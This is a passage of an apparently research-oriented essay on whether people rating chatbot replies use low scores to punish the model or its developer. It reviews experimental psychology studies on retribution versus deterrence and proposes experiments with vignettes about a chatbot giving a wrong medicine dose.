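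Retraining is even less like punishment in the ordinary sense. Ungless and colleagues discuss it as conditioning, where people train a machine with negative stimuli such as minus points, and call this arguably a form of rehabilitation. They expect the public to want something more human. If they are right, a rater who wants revenge might not think of a low score as a way to get it. An experimenter could test this by describing the same insulting reply to all raters and asking how much of a punishment it would be to give the model a low score, retrain it or delete it. Raters who don't see a low score as a punishment are unlikely to use one deliberately as a sanction.

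Ungless and colleagues also ask whether people expect different things of robots and AI without a body, and whether a humanlike design could change whom people blame. Both questions matter for chatbots, which have no face but talk fluently. Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022) found in *When your boss is a robot* that workers were more spiteful to robot supervisors that seemed more human. If the same holds for text, people might seek more retribution for a sneering reply to a parent than for an equally harmful error message.

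People's considered judgments may not match their impulses. Ungless and colleagues contrast Lima's survey with an older experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, in which people gave up some of their own money so that a computer that had treated them unfairly would get less. Participants later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. Raters who deny wanting to punish a model may therefore still do it in the moment.

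### Is the developer the real target?

A rater who condemns an output might be blaming the company that built the chatbot. A parent who asks a chatbot about a painkiller and gets insulted might naturally ask who released it. Danaher suspects that people will more often blame the manufacturers and programmers than the robot. He compares the robot to a corporation. After the 2008 financial crisis, he points out, many people weren't content with fining or dissolving banks and wanted individual bankers to suffer.

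Lima and colleagues' participants wanted to punish other parties, such as the manufacturer, but they rated each party separately and still gave the machine some punishment. Blame for the developer therefore can't easily explain the whole result. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, separated the targets more cleanly with 307 people in the US, Japan and Germany. Participants read about a general who sends out an aircraft and a pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers. Some read that the pilot was human, others that it was an AI system. All rated the pilot's and the general's responsibility on separate seven-point scales, and judged causal responsibility separately from moral responsibility.

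Participants held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human pilot, by 0.62 standard deviations in the US, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. The AI pilot's average rating was still above the scale's midpoint overall. Participants held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations, and the average for general and pilot together didn't differ significantly between the two versions. This is consistent with people dividing a fixed amount of responsibility between the two, but doesn't prove it, because a sample of this size could miss a modest difference in the total.

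Responsibility also differs from punishment. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, used actual punishment as a measure of blame, and found that people who delegated a task to a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who delegated it to a human. This contrasts with the general's case, where responsibility increased. Feier and colleagues caution that they don't know what their participants were thinking when they punished. An experimenter who wants to know where raters direct their penalties should therefore ask for penalties rather than rely on ratings of responsibility.

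No published study seems to have tested whether raters take points off an AI's reply to punish the model, but a simple experiment could. After reading an insulting reply that gives the correct drug dose, each rater would state how many points the reply should lose, how much punishment the model should get and how much the developer should get. Each scale should start at zero, so that raters can choose no penalty, and the questions should appear in random order. Angry raters may punish everyone, so the experimenter should compare raters who want to punish the developer equally but differ about the model. If those who want to punish the model more also take more points off the reply, they are probably using the rating partly to punish the model.

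This comparison is only correlational, so a randomised version would give stronger evidence. Lima and colleagues propose testing whether punishing a system's manufacturer makes people punish the AI less. For ratings, the experimenter could tell half the raters that a regulator has already fined the developer for the insult. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the insult's harm justifies a penalty of 1 point, and that raters deduct 5 points if the developer hasn't been fined and 3 if it has. About half of the excess penalty of 4 points would then depend on the developer having gone unpunished. The other half might be aimed at the model, or at a developer whose fine seemed too small. Both groups must also be told the same thing about whether the fault has been fixed, because the fine could otherwise reduce the raters' penalty by making future insults seem less likely.

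The experimenter could instead change how culpable the developer seems. Some raters would be told that the company ignored repeated warnings about insulting replies, and others that it tested the model carefully and found no problems. The insult harms the parent equally in both cases, so honest ratings of that harm should not differ. If raters penalized the careless company's model more, that would suggest they wanted to punish the company, unless they also inferred that the model was more dangerous in other ways.

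A penalty aimed at the developer can be retributive or a reasonable attempt at deterrence, because a company can weigh the cost of bad ratings against the cost of fixing its chatbot. Finding that raters blame the developer would therefore identify their target but not their motive.

### From survey answers to routine scoring

People may be less punitive toward a machine in front of them than toward one in a survey. In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021), a small humanoid robot told people that it had let four miners die when it could have diverted a train and killed one. In two online studies, 108 Americans gave an average punishment rating of 2.64 for the deaths and 106 Dutch participants gave 2.18, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those ratings are 27% and 20% of the way up the scale, compared with 47% for the machines in Lima and colleagues' survey.

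The numbers could be low partly because most of the online participants said they wouldn't have diverted the train either. But Lee and colleagues also ran the study in a laboratory, where 106 people sat alone with the robot and 71 of them would have diverted the train. They still conclude that people were unwilling to blame or punish the robot. Participants who became angrier or more disgusted tended to want more punishment, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.40. Punishment may therefore follow emotion even where it is rare, which is a reason to measure raters' anger as well as their scores.

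Scoring outputs differs from both settings. Lima and colleagues asked directly about punishment, which may have led some participants to consider it, whereas a rater is usually told to judge quality. A rater also sees many replies, most of them far less serious than a war crime, and may be too bored to feel indignant. These differences suggest retribution would be weaker in ratings than in surveys.

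On the other hand, a low score is a much easier punishment to impose on software than prison or a fine, and the rater loses nothing by taking off an extra star. Ungless and colleagues suggest that a structured way to give an AI negative feedback could improve the training data, and ask whether people would accept it as an outlet for informal punishment. These two aims could conflict, because if people use the feedback to vent their anger, the data will reflect that anger as well as the model's faults.

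An experimenter could test whether survey answers predict ratings by giving the same people a survey and a rating task, on different days so that the survey doesn't influence the ratings. The survey would ask how much they want to punish an AI for a serious harm. The rating task would include the insulting reply and the tenfold overdose among many ordinary replies. If the people who are most punitive in the survey don't penalise the insult more than its harm justifies, surveys about killer robots don't predict well how raters behave.

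## What can be learned by varying how severe and how detectable a harm is?

In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) varied facts about a crime, such as how hard it was to detect, to see which changed the sentence. They concluded that people base sentences on what offenders deserve, not on deterring future crimes. Their experiments are good evidence that people don't calculate the best deterrent, but weaker evidence that people are retributive. The method would reveal even less about raters of AI outputs, because raters who honestly report harm can produce the same pattern as retributive raters.

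### Crossing desert with deterrence

Carlsmith and colleagues first checked whether ordinary people connect particular facts with desert or with deterrence. They described both theories to 117 Princeton students, who then assigned nine pieces of information to one theory or to neither. Most students assigned the size of the harm (76%) and extenuating circumstances (69%) to desert, and the detection rate (68%) and publicity (76%) to deterrence.

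In Study 1, 336 Princeton students each read about one crime and rated how severe the punishment should be, from 1 to 7. Carlsmith and colleagues varied how much punishment the offender deserved and how strong the case for deterrence was, and combined the two factors in all four ways. They did this with three sets of crimes:

- A clerk stole $5,600 from a shop, or the owner of a dry-cleaning chain dumped toxic chemicals that could seep into drinking water. The crime was either easy or almost impossible to detect.
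- An executive skimmed money from currency conversions, either to help underpaid factory workers overseas or to pay his gambling debts. Again, the crime was either easy or almost impossible to detect.
- The clerk and the dry cleaner appeared again, but this time the sentence would get either wide publicity or almost none. Publicity matters for deterrence because a punishment can't deter people who never hear about it.

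The average rating was 4.1 for offenders who deserved less punishment and 5.4 for those who deserved more. This was the difference between a prison sentence of several months and one of slightly more than a year. The deterrence factors changed the average by only 0.1, which wasn't significant. When the executive's motive changed but his crime stayed the same, the average rose from 3.7 to 4.5.

Study 2, with 329 students, makes it unlikely that students simply overlooked the information about detection. Carlsmith and colleagues strengthened both factors and asked students how they saw the crime. Ratings of how hard it was to detect rose from 2.8 to 5.6 between the easy and hard cases, while ratings of seriousness rose only from 3.9 to 5.6 between the cases that deserved less and more punishment. The difference in detection still had no significant effect on the punishment, whereas desert raised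 the punishment from 2.9 to 5.0.

In the same study, 96 students sentenced the offender twice more, once as a believer in desert and once as a believer in deterrence. Their own sentences had averaged 3.8, much closer to the 3.7 they gave as believers in desert than to the 4.8 they gave as believers in deterrence. This evidence is useful because it doesn't require the students to know how detection and deterrence are related. However, they always gave their own sentences first, and may have felt they had to change something when asked to think about deterrence.

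Study 3 compared 351 students' stated priorities with the punishments they chose. A company had discovered an embezzlement but not the culprit, and the students rated how much it should spend on catching the culprit and on preventing similar crimes. They rated prevention higher, at 5.5 against 4.2. After learning that the company had caught the embezzler, they gave a longer sentence if the money had been spent on gambling than if it had gone to poor workers, and ignored how hard the crime was to detect.

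The paper's abstract misleadingly describes "strongly stated preferences for deterrence theory". When Carlsmith and colleagues asked the students directly which theory they supported, the students rated desert slightly higher than deterrence (5.4 versus 4.7). They preferred prevention only in the spending question. Even there, they wanted to spend more on prevention when the motive was worse, but not when the crime was harder to detect.

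### Reoffending, damages and information

Another forward-looking reason to imprison people is to stop them from committing more crimes. Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000), in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*, had 54 students sentence offenders in ten cases. The students gave longer sentences for more serious crimes but not for offenders who were more likely to reoffend. In a second experiment, with 83 students, participants did want to lock the offender up to prevent further harm when a brain tumour had caused the violence. Raters may see a faulty model as more like the offender with the tumour than like an ordinary criminal, so they might care about recurrence even if people who sentence criminals don't.

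The frequency of a crime also seems to matter little. Carlsmith and colleagues asked another 138 students to choose a punishment for dumping toxic waste, and then gave them new information. If the harm from dumping had grown over the past ten years, 21% more students raised the punishment than if it had stayed the same. If the crime had become more common, only 5% more did, which wasn't a significant difference.

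Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999), in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, tested detection with 699 people in Phoenix who were eligible for jury service. Each read three personal injury cases in which a company already had to pay the victim $200,000 in compensation, and decided how much more it should pay in punitive damages. The cases stated how often companies end up paying victims in such situations. If the total payment should equal the harm divided by the chance of having to pay, the punitive damages should vary enormously:

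| Chance that the company pays | Punitive damages under the formula | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $19,800,000 | $893,769 |
| 1 in 10 | $1,800,000 | $973,268 |
| 1 in 5 | $800,000 | $1,012,069 |

The jurors' awards were close to the formula's amount when companies paid in one case out of five, but less than a twentieth of it when companies paid in one out of a hundred. The small differences between the average awards weren't significant, and they went in the opposite direction from what deterrence would predict. This null result is more convincing than the one from Princeton because the sample was more varied and the formula predicted a large effect.

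Another way to study motives is to see what people want to know before they punish. *The roles of retribution and utility in determining punishment* (Carlsmith, 2006) found that people consistently preferred information related to retribution, and that having it made them more confident in their sentences. *An eye for an eye…* (Jarrett, 2006) describes one of these experiments, in which 42 students could choose five kinds of information about a crime and tended to choose items related to retribution first. *A Closer Look at an Eye for an Eye* (Keller, Oswald and colleagues, 2010) modified the task to make it a stricter test. The overall pattern changed a lot, but retribution was still the most important motive in all three studies.

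Rehren and Zisman, in *Testing the Intuitive Retributivism Dual Process Model*, ran a preregistered version with 342 people in the UK. A participant's first choice earned five points for the motive it related to, the second earned four, and so on, for a total of 15. Among participants who received no special instructions, retribution averaged 9.18 points, preventing the offender from committing more crimes 5.57, and deterrence 0.25. Rehren and Zisman point out that it may take more steps to see why deterrence information is relevant. The harm done is an obvious thing to ask about, but the frequency of a crime matters only to someone who has already thought about how punishment affects other people. The near-zero score may therefore understate how much people care about deterrence.

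Asking people why they chose a punishment is a poor substitute for these experiments. Carlsmith (2008), in *On Justifying Punishment*, found that the reasons 133 people gave for their sentences didn't correlate with how retributively they had punished. In a second study, 125 people liked laws based on deterrence in the abstract but often rejected the results of applying them. The materials included a school policy of expelling any student who broke the drug rules, whatever the type or amount of drug. Raters might likewise approve of a rule for scoring AI outputs and then refuse to follow it for a particular reply.

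### Does the pattern show retribution?

The best deterrent punishment rises with the harm a crime does. If two crimes are equally common and equally hard to detect, preventing the worse one does more good, so it is worth punishing more heavily. Carlsmith and colleagues nonetheless treat the effect of seriousness as evidence of retribution. They argue that seriousness isn't part of the calculation in Bentham's original theory, so a society where murder is rare needn't punish it severely, which would be an odd way to prevent harm.

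Carlsmith (2008) gives another defence, which is that a believer in deterrence needn't worry about punishing minor crimes too harshly, because if the threat is severe enough, nobody will commit the crime or suffer the punishment. He suggests that Draco, the Athenian lawgiver who made death the penalty for almost every crime, may have reasoned this way. The argument works only if the threat never fails and courts never convict the innocent. If the threat fails to stop a thief, he already faces death, so the law can't deter him from murder as well.

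The case for retribution therefore depends on the effect of mitigating motives and the lack of an effect of detection. The evidence from motives is weakened because the embezzler's motive also changes the consequences. The money does some good if it goes to underpaid workers but probably none if it goes to loan sharks. The students in Study 3 rated the embezzlement as less serious when it helped the workers (3.7 instead of 4.5), so someone who cared only about net harm could also have given the lower sentence.

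Ordinary people also seem to think that motive matters for deterrence. Carlsmith and colleagues' validation study forced students to choose one theory for each fact. In *Judging the Goring Ox*, Goodwin and Benforado (2014) instead asked 121 Americans to rate, from 1 to 5, how important each fact was to each theory. Participants rated the size of the harm at 4.43 for retribution and 4.46 for deterrence, and the offender's motive at 3.81 for retribution and 3.67 for deterrence. Neither difference was significant. They rated detection as more important for deterrence (3.27) than for retribution (2.85), but even for deterrence they rated it much lower than the size of the harm.

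People who sincerely want to deter crime could therefore respond strongly to harm and motive and barely to detection. The students whom Carlsmith and colleagues asked to think about deterrence in Study 2 did much the same. Although their instructions said that an offence needs a more severe punishment if the authorities are unlikely to catch the offender, they raised their sentences whether the crime was easy or hard to detect. They seem to have thought that deterrence just means being harsher, so ignoring detection is weak evidence that someone isn't trying to deter crime.

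Ignorance of deterrence theory can't be the whole explanation, though. Schkade and colleagues also questioned 84 law students at the University of Chicago, who learn about optimal deterrence in their required courses. Three-quarters opposed raising tax penalties in Utah to make up for a shortage of tax agents there, and 84% opposed a judge's decision to cancel punitive damages because the victim was certain to seek and receive compensation. These students probably understood the theory and rejected it. Some may have objected mainly to treating people in Utah and California differently, but the principle that the same offence should get the same penalty everywhere is close to the idea of desert.

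Carlsmith and colleagues suggest that people think about deterrence when they set penalties for a type of crime, and about desert when they sentence an individual. They didn't test this, and the tax example counts against it, because most students rejected the tax policy even though it was a general one. The suggestion may still be true for people who haven't studied law. If so, raters could ignore detectability when they score one reply but consider it when they write a rule for scoring thousands.

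### An experiment for AI outputs

An experimenter could use the same method with a chatbot's replies by varying how severe a fault is, how often raters miss it and how likely it is to recur. To help separate honest reports of harm from retribution, the experimenter could randomly give each rater one of three instructions: report how much harm the reply would do, choose the penalty that would most improve the model, or simply rate the reply.

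Two of the eight possible vignettes might read as follows.

> **Severe, often missed and more common.** A parent asks a chatbot how much liquid painkiller to give a feverish toddler. The reply is polite but recommends ten times the correct dose. About 5% of parents would follow it. Raters have very little time to read each reply, and only two in ten will notice the error. Unless training fixes this fault, it will occur in 20 of every 10,000 conversations about children's medicine.

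> **Milder, usually noticed and less common.** A parent asks a chatbot how much liquid painkiller to give a feverish toddler. The reply is polite but recommends twice the correct dose. About 5% of parents would follow it. Raters have plenty of time to read each reply, and eight in ten will notice the error. Unless training fixes this fault, it will occur in 10 of every 10,000 conversations about children's medicine.

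Some of this wording keeps other things equal. Parents would often miss the same errors that raters miss, which would make those errors more dangerous, so the chance that a parent follows the advice is the same in both vignettes. In both, raters miss errors because they lack time. Schkade and colleagues suspect that a low chance of detection can make an offence seem stealthy and so increase outrage, and a rater might feel the same about a model that seemed to hide its mistakes.

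Darley (2010), in *Citizens' Assignments of Punishments for Moral Transgressions*, suggests varying the risk of reoffending by describing an offender as having either a clean record or several similar past crimes. A record of past faults could make a model seem more blameworthy as well as more likely to repeat the fault, so the vignettes instead include a forecast of whether the fault will recur.

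All participants would learn that the developer will train the model on the average score for one example of each fault, without correcting for raters who miss the fault or for how common it is. Without this information, a rater who wanted to improve the model could sensibly leave these corrections to the developer. Participants would also learn that training can't fix every fault, and that the size of the penalties determines which faults it fixes first. Each participant would then state how many points every rater who notices the fault should take off, on a scale with no upper limit.

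Let $H$ be the expected harm each time the fault occurs, $n$ the share of raters who notice it, and $k$ how common it is compared with the rarer version. A rater who wanted the average penalty to match the harm that the fault will do should choose

$$P = \frac{Hk}{n}$$

The report baseline is still $P = H$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the double dose has an expected harm of 2 and the tenfold dose has one of 10:

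| Dose | Raters who notice | Penalty when reporting harm | Penalty when teaching, rarer fault | Penalty when teaching, more common fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 8 in 10 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Double | 2 in 10 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Tenfold | 8 in 10 | 10 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Tenfold | 2 in 10 | 10 | 50 | 100 |

A retributive rater should also deduct more points for the tenfold dose, but has no reason to respond to the other two factors unless the model seems sneaky or incorrigible. The size of a retributive penalty is hard to predict. It could be 5 points for the smaller dose and 25 for the tenfold one, or 2 and 10, the same as in an honest report.

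After choosing a penalty, participants would answer questions that check whether the vignettes worked. They would estimate how many raters out of ten would notice the error, how often it would recur, how bad an overdose would be and how many parents would follow the advice. They would also rate how deceptive the model seemed. Most importantly, they would say whether raters who notice a commonly missed fault and want to fix it should take off more points, fewer or the same number. Participants who answer "the same" may ignore detectability because of how they think training works.

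The group told to improve the model shows whether the test works. If these raters take off about four times as much when only two in ten notice the error, people can use the detection rate when they have a reason to. If they don't, we can infer little about motives from the other groups' results, just as we could infer little about whether the students wanted to deter crime from their failure to adjust for detection.

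If the teaching group responds to missed errors but the group that simply rates the reply doesn't, the raters in the second group are probably not trying to teach the model in the way the formula describes. They could still be honest reporters or retributive. If they take off 25 points for the tenfold dose while the reporting group takes off 10, retribution becomes more plausible, although they may just be using the scale differently. Giving every participant the same reference point, such as 1 point for a mildly rude reply, would reduce that problem. Matching penalties wouldn't rule out retribution, because retributive raters may think the wrong deserves a penalty equal to its harm.

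A handful of enormous penalties could dominate an average on an unlimited scale, so Schkade and colleagues analysed the logarithms of their jurors' awards. The same approach would suit ratings, with penalties of zero counted separately because zero has no logarithm. It would also be wise to decide in advance how small an effect of detectability will count as no effect, since a small experiment can easily miss a real one.

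Averages could hide a minority of raters who think about teaching. In Study 1, Carlsmith and colleagues classed 26% of students as supporters of deterrence, and there was weak evidence that these students responded more to detection than the supporters of desert did. Showing each person one vignette can't reveal such differences, and showing them eight nearly identical vignettes would make the purpose obvious. Schkade and colleagues compromised by showing each juror all three detection rates, each in a different case. Raters could similarly see several combinations, such as a dosage error that raters often miss and a legal error that they usually notice, with the pairings varied at random between people. Each rater would also give several scores, which could help to reveal what that person is penalising.

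## Do people still punish when punishment can change nothing?

People who ignore detection rates when they choose a sentence may want to deter crime but misunderstand how deterrence works. Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity by making deterrence impossible. Even participants who know no theory can see that a punishment can't teach wrongdoers anything if they never find out about it. In several experiments, people still punished in secret, although they often punished more when the wrongdoer would learn about it. Researchers disagree about why people punished in secret.

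### Punishing in secret

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, had 111 young men in Zurich play 54 trust games each for real money. In each game, the man (the punisher) interacted anonymously with two new people, a bystander and a trustee:

1. The punisher and the bystander each had 5 Swiss francs, which they could entrust to the trustee. Any money they entrusted grew to between two and six times its value.
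2. The trustee returned 0%, 25% or 50% of the money to one of them. A computer chose how much the other got back.
3. The punisher received another 5 francs and could spend any of it to make the trustee poorer. Each 0.10 francs he spent took 0.20 francs from the trustee.

The punisher was the victim of any unfairness when the trustee chose how much to return to the punisher, and only an observer when the trustee's choice affected the bystander. In other games the computer made both choices, so the trustee was not to blame for either.

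In open games, the trustee later received a message revealing whether the punisher had taken any money. In hidden games, the trustee still lost the money but received no message. Trustees couldn't work out the loss from their final payment, because they didn't know how much the entrusted money had grown or how much the computer had given back. The punishers had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started.

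Each motive predicts a different pattern. The table shows whether a punisher with only that motive would spend more on punishing a trustee when the transfer is unfair than when it is fair.

| Motive | Open, trustee chose | Hidden, trustee chose | Computer chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Yes | No | No |
| Retribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spite or dislike of inequality | Yes | Yes | Yes |

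In the hidden games, retribution appears as the extra money punishers spend against trustees who chose to be unfair, compared with trustees whose computer made the same transfer. The difference in spending between open and hidden games measures how much punishers value the trustee finding out about the punishment.

The next table gives effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) for the amount that punishers spent. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

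| Effect on spending | Victims | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Share returned, in open games | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Share returned, in hidden games | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Extra effect of the share returned when the trustee chose it, in hidden games | 0.61 | 0.51 |

The observers' result of 0.47 narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.052), but the share returned did significantly affect how likely they were to punish in secret. Punishers also spent more when the trustee would find out, with an effect size of 0.66 for observers and 0.68 for victims. The victims' extra spending went mainly toward punishing trustees who had returned nothing.

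Being the victim increased secret punishment of trustees who chose to return nothing (0.52). It did not significantly increase the extra amount punishers spent when the trustee would find out. Being harmed personally therefore seems to strengthen the desire for retribution more than the desire to communicate. Raters usually judge replies to other people's questions, so they are more like the observers than the victims.

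This is good evidence that some people will pay to make a wrongdoer worse off even when it can't deter anyone. People might punish in secret out of a habit formed in everyday life, where the person punished usually notices. But someone who punishes out of habit, knowing it will do no good, is at least not calculating consequences.

The difference in punishment between open and hidden games is harder to interpret. Crockett and colleagues attribute it mainly to a wish to communicate norms, but acknowledge that punishers may also want the message to hurt. If so, part of the difference is retributive, and the hidden games understate retribution.

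### Punishers' own explanations

After the games, the men rated how much various motives had influenced them. The average was 3.06 out of 5 for deterrence and 1.75 for retribution. Men who rated deterrence higher spent more extra money on open punishment (the correlation was 0.42), but ratings of retribution had almost no correlation (0.02) with retributive spending in the hidden games.

Crockett and colleagues suggest that people may lack insight into their motives or be reluctant to admit them. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it appears, because the p-values they report for these correlations fit a sample of about 45 people rather than 111. With 45 people, the true correlation for retribution could plausibly be anywhere from -0.28 to 0.31, so some punishers may know that they are retributive.

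In *Does suffering suffice?*, Bauer and Poama (2020) surveyed about 900 people on what punishment is for. They concluded that fewer people believe offenders should suffer because they deserve it than the philosopher Michael Moore claims. The men in Zurich also mostly disowned retribution, although as a group they still paid for it.

### Estimating each motive by subtraction

*The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children* (Twardawski and Hilbig, 2020) adapted the game for 238 German schoolchildren aged 9 to 12. Each participant imagined watching another child, the distributor, share ten piggy banks with a receiver. A fair distributor gave away five and an unfair one two. The piggy banks held random numbers of coins, so even a fair distributor could end up richer by luck. In every round the distributor had 24 coins, the receiver had 6 and the participant had 10. For each coin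 the participant spent on punishment, the distributor lost two.

| Round | Distributor | Who learns of the punishment | Mean coins spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Fair but lucky | Nobody | 4.55 |
| Hidden | Unfair | Nobody | 5.10 |
| Private | Unfair | The distributor | 6.18 |
| Public | Unfair | A bystander | 6.38 |

Subtracting one round from another gives an estimate for each motive:

- **Retribution:** 5.10 - 4.55 = 0.55 coins (*d* = 0.19)
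- **Teaching the distributor a lesson:** 6.18 - 5.10 = 1.08 coins (*d* = 0.37)
- **Discouraging other people:** 6.38 - 5.10 = 1.28 coins (*d* = 0.40)

Counting all 5.10 coins of hidden punishment as retribution would overestimate retribution about ninefold, because in the control round the children spent nearly as much punishing a distributor who had done nothing wrong.

Subtraction works only if each round adds one motive and leaves the others unchanged. In the private round, children may also have wanted the distributor to feel bad. That can't explain the extra spending in the public round, where the distributor never found out, so that round is better evidence that children wanted to prevent future unfairness. The estimates for the two kinds of prevention shouldn't be added, because no round informed both the distributor and the bystander.

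The order of the rounds is a more serious problem, because every child played them in the order shown and average spending rose each time. Spending could also have risen because the children were getting used to punishing or guessed that the researchers expected a change. The other players were imaginary, and the study did not formally test whether the children understood the rules, although they rated the tasks as easy. The four averages illustrate the method well but are weak evidence for how large each motive is.

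### Do punishers want to send a message?

Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues (2013) objected in *Folk Retributivism and the Communication Confound* that the wrongdoers in earlier studies of retribution could be expected to know about their punishment. People who seemed to want retribution might therefore have wanted to express disapproval or point out that the wrongdoer had broken a rule.

Researchers tested this in an online game with real money. One participant could destroy some of another's tokens, and a third could then take tokens from the destroyer. Some of the third participants read that the destroyer was expecting a payment and would notice a deduction. Others read that the destroyer didn't know about the payment and wouldn't notice a deduction. People were no less likely to punish a destroyer who would never know about it, and a survey version of the game gave the same result.

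Nadelhoffer and colleagues' result counters the objection that people punish only to communicate, but it doesn't show that communication adds nothing. According to their supplement, 180 people took part in the real-money study, split at random between five conditions, only two of which contained punishers. If the groups were about equal, each had around 36 people, too few to reliably detect a difference much smaller than 0.67 standard deviations.

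Other researchers give more weight to the message that punishment sends. In-Mind's popular article *When does revenge taste sweet?* describes experiments in which avengers were most satisfied when the offender understood the reason for the punishment. But people can enjoy being understood without having punished for that purpose, so Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, tested whether people would give up some punishment to explain it.

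Researchers recruited 1,959 people online and matched them in pairs. One person, the allocator, divided 50 tedious tasks between the two, and both earned $1.50 however the work was split. The researchers secretly limited allocators to keeping five or ten tasks, so every recipient faced what looked like a selfish choice. Recipients then learned of a surprise $1 bonus, which allocators were not always told about. Recipients could leave the allocator's bonus alone, cut it by 50 cents or cut it by 90 cents, at no cost to themselves.

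Only the 50-cent cut could come with a message. A recipient who wanted the allocator to know about the punishment therefore had to give up 40 cents of it. The message varied between groups, and the final analysis covered 805 recipients:

| Message with the 50-cent cut | Recipients who chose that cut |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Notice of the cut | 26% |
| Notice and the reason | 41% |
| Notice, the reason and the fact that the partner decided | 34% |

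Recipients expected a bare notice to make the allocator feel bad, but adding one to the 50-cent cut increased the share who chose that cut by only 6 percentage points, which wasn't significant. Adding the reason increased the share by another 15 points. Most of the increase came from people who would otherwise have cut 90 cents, while the share who didn't punish barely changed. Recipients didn't expect the reason to hurt more than the bare notice, so a wish to cause extra suffering doesn't explain why more of them chose the cut when it included the reason.

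Molnar and colleagues conclude that there is very little evidence for pure retribution, by which they mean wanting the wrongdoer to suffer. But the 95% confidence interval for the effect of a bare notice runs from about -3 to 15 points, so the experiment can't rule out that the wish to cause suffering matters about as much as the wish to explain.

Some recipients may have wanted to teach the allocator a lesson. Those who thought the 50-cent cut would make the allocator treat others better were more likely to choose it. Adjusting for this belief reduced the effect of the explanation by only about 17%, and Molnar and colleagues infer that most of the effect has another cause. But recipients reported the belief in a single question after choosing. Adjusting for such a rough measure removes only part of the motive's influence, so the wish to teach may account for more than 17% of the effect.

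### How far do the results conflict?

Much of the conflict is about what to call secret punishment. Molnar and colleagues found that 63% of recipients still cut the bonus when no message was available. They call this distributive justice, meaning a wish to restore a fair allocation. But if retribution means penalising someone because the wrong deserves it, the wrongdoer doesn't have to suffer or even notice, so some of those secret cuts could be retributive.

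We can't tell how many, because Molnar and colleagues had no condition in which a computer divided the work. A recipient given 40 of the 50 tasks for the same pay might have cut the bonus only to make the outcome more equal, whoever was to blame. Crockett and colleagues' games with a computer address this problem, and their punishers also had to pay to punish, so their study is better evidence that people will punish a deliberate wrong in secret.

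Researchers disagree about why people punish more when the wrongdoer will find out. Crockett and colleagues emphasise norm enforcement, whereas Molnar and colleagues think people want to be understood even if nobody's behaviour will improve. Molnar and colleagues have the better evidence because they varied separately whether wrongdoers learned of the punishment and whether they learned the reason for it.

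A wish to be understood is hard to classify as either retributive or consequence-tracking. When people want to be understood for its own sake, the wish isn't consequence-tracking, because it prevents no harm. It is retributive if they think wrongdoers deserve to hear why they are being punished, but they might just want recognition. Hiding a punishment removes the chance to satisfy this wish as well as the chance to deter, so a drop in punishment doesn't prove that people wanted to deter.

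### Differences between people

Averages can also hide that many people don't punish at all. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) had 2,010 people in the UK and the US play six games in which another player either stole 20 pence or did nothing. Participants could pay 10 pence to take money from that player, usually 30 pence. The games differed in whether the theft left the thief richer than the victim, whether a computer decided on the theft, and whether the victim was the participant or someone else. Claessens and colleagues compared each person's twelve decisions with the patterns nine strategies would predict.

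About 43% of people never punished. Another 7% punished only when it made everyone's payoffs more equal, and 6% only when it stopped them from having less than the other player. The patterns for revenge, deterrence and enforcing norms each fitted about 1% of people or fewer, and 41% didn't fit any pattern exactly.

Retribution may be more common than the "revenge" pattern suggests. That pattern required people to punish a player who gained from a theft that the computer had chosen, which someone who cares about desert would have little reason to do. Someone who punished deliberate thefts because the thief deserved it would instead match the pattern for enforcing norms if they punished every such theft, or the one for deterrence if they punished only thefts from themselves. None of the games hid the punishment from the thief, so they can't separate retribution from these forward-looking motives.

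Even so, those two patterns together fitted only about 2% of people, which suggests that few people respond to deliberate wrongs but ignore inequality. However, matching all twelve decisions is a strict test. When Claessens and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for occasional slips, never punishing was still the most common strategy and egalitarian punishment came second, but enforcing norms was among the next most common.

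The cost of punishing probably matters too. Among the people who never punished, 72% agreed that they didn't want to pay to reduce anyone's bonus but would have done it for free. This may help explain why secret punishment was so common in Molnar and colleagues' experiment, where punishing was free.

People's stated reasons were more informative here than in Zurich, predicting behaviour for several strategies, including egalitarian punishment and enforcing norms. The link was unclear for revenge and deterrence, but so few people followed those strategies that a link would have been hard to detect.

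### What a secret punishment still achieves

The evidence supports only the claim that some people will punish a deliberate wrong even when they know that punishing it can't improve anyone's behaviour. It doesn't establish what share of people would do this, because that depends on the cost of punishing, who was wronged and how much inequality the wrong created.

The punishments in these experiments also had some effect. A trustee who never heard about the punishment still went home with less money, which is what some retributive people want. The experiments therefore don't show whether people would impose a penalty that took nothing from the wrongdoer and taught nobody anything. A low score that a developer throws away is much closer to such a penalty, so raters who learn that their scores will have no effect may behave differently from the men in Zurich.

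## What happens when raters are told whether their rating will change the model?

An experimenter can tell some raters that developers will train the model on their scores, and tell others that their scores can't change it. Under this futility manipulation, raters in the second group who would take points off only to teach the model should no longer do so. No published study seems to have tried this with people who rate chatbots' replies. The closest evidence, from a bargaining game, suggests that people punish unfairness more when they think an AI will learn from their choices.

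### Paying to train a fairer AI

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split $10 and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything.

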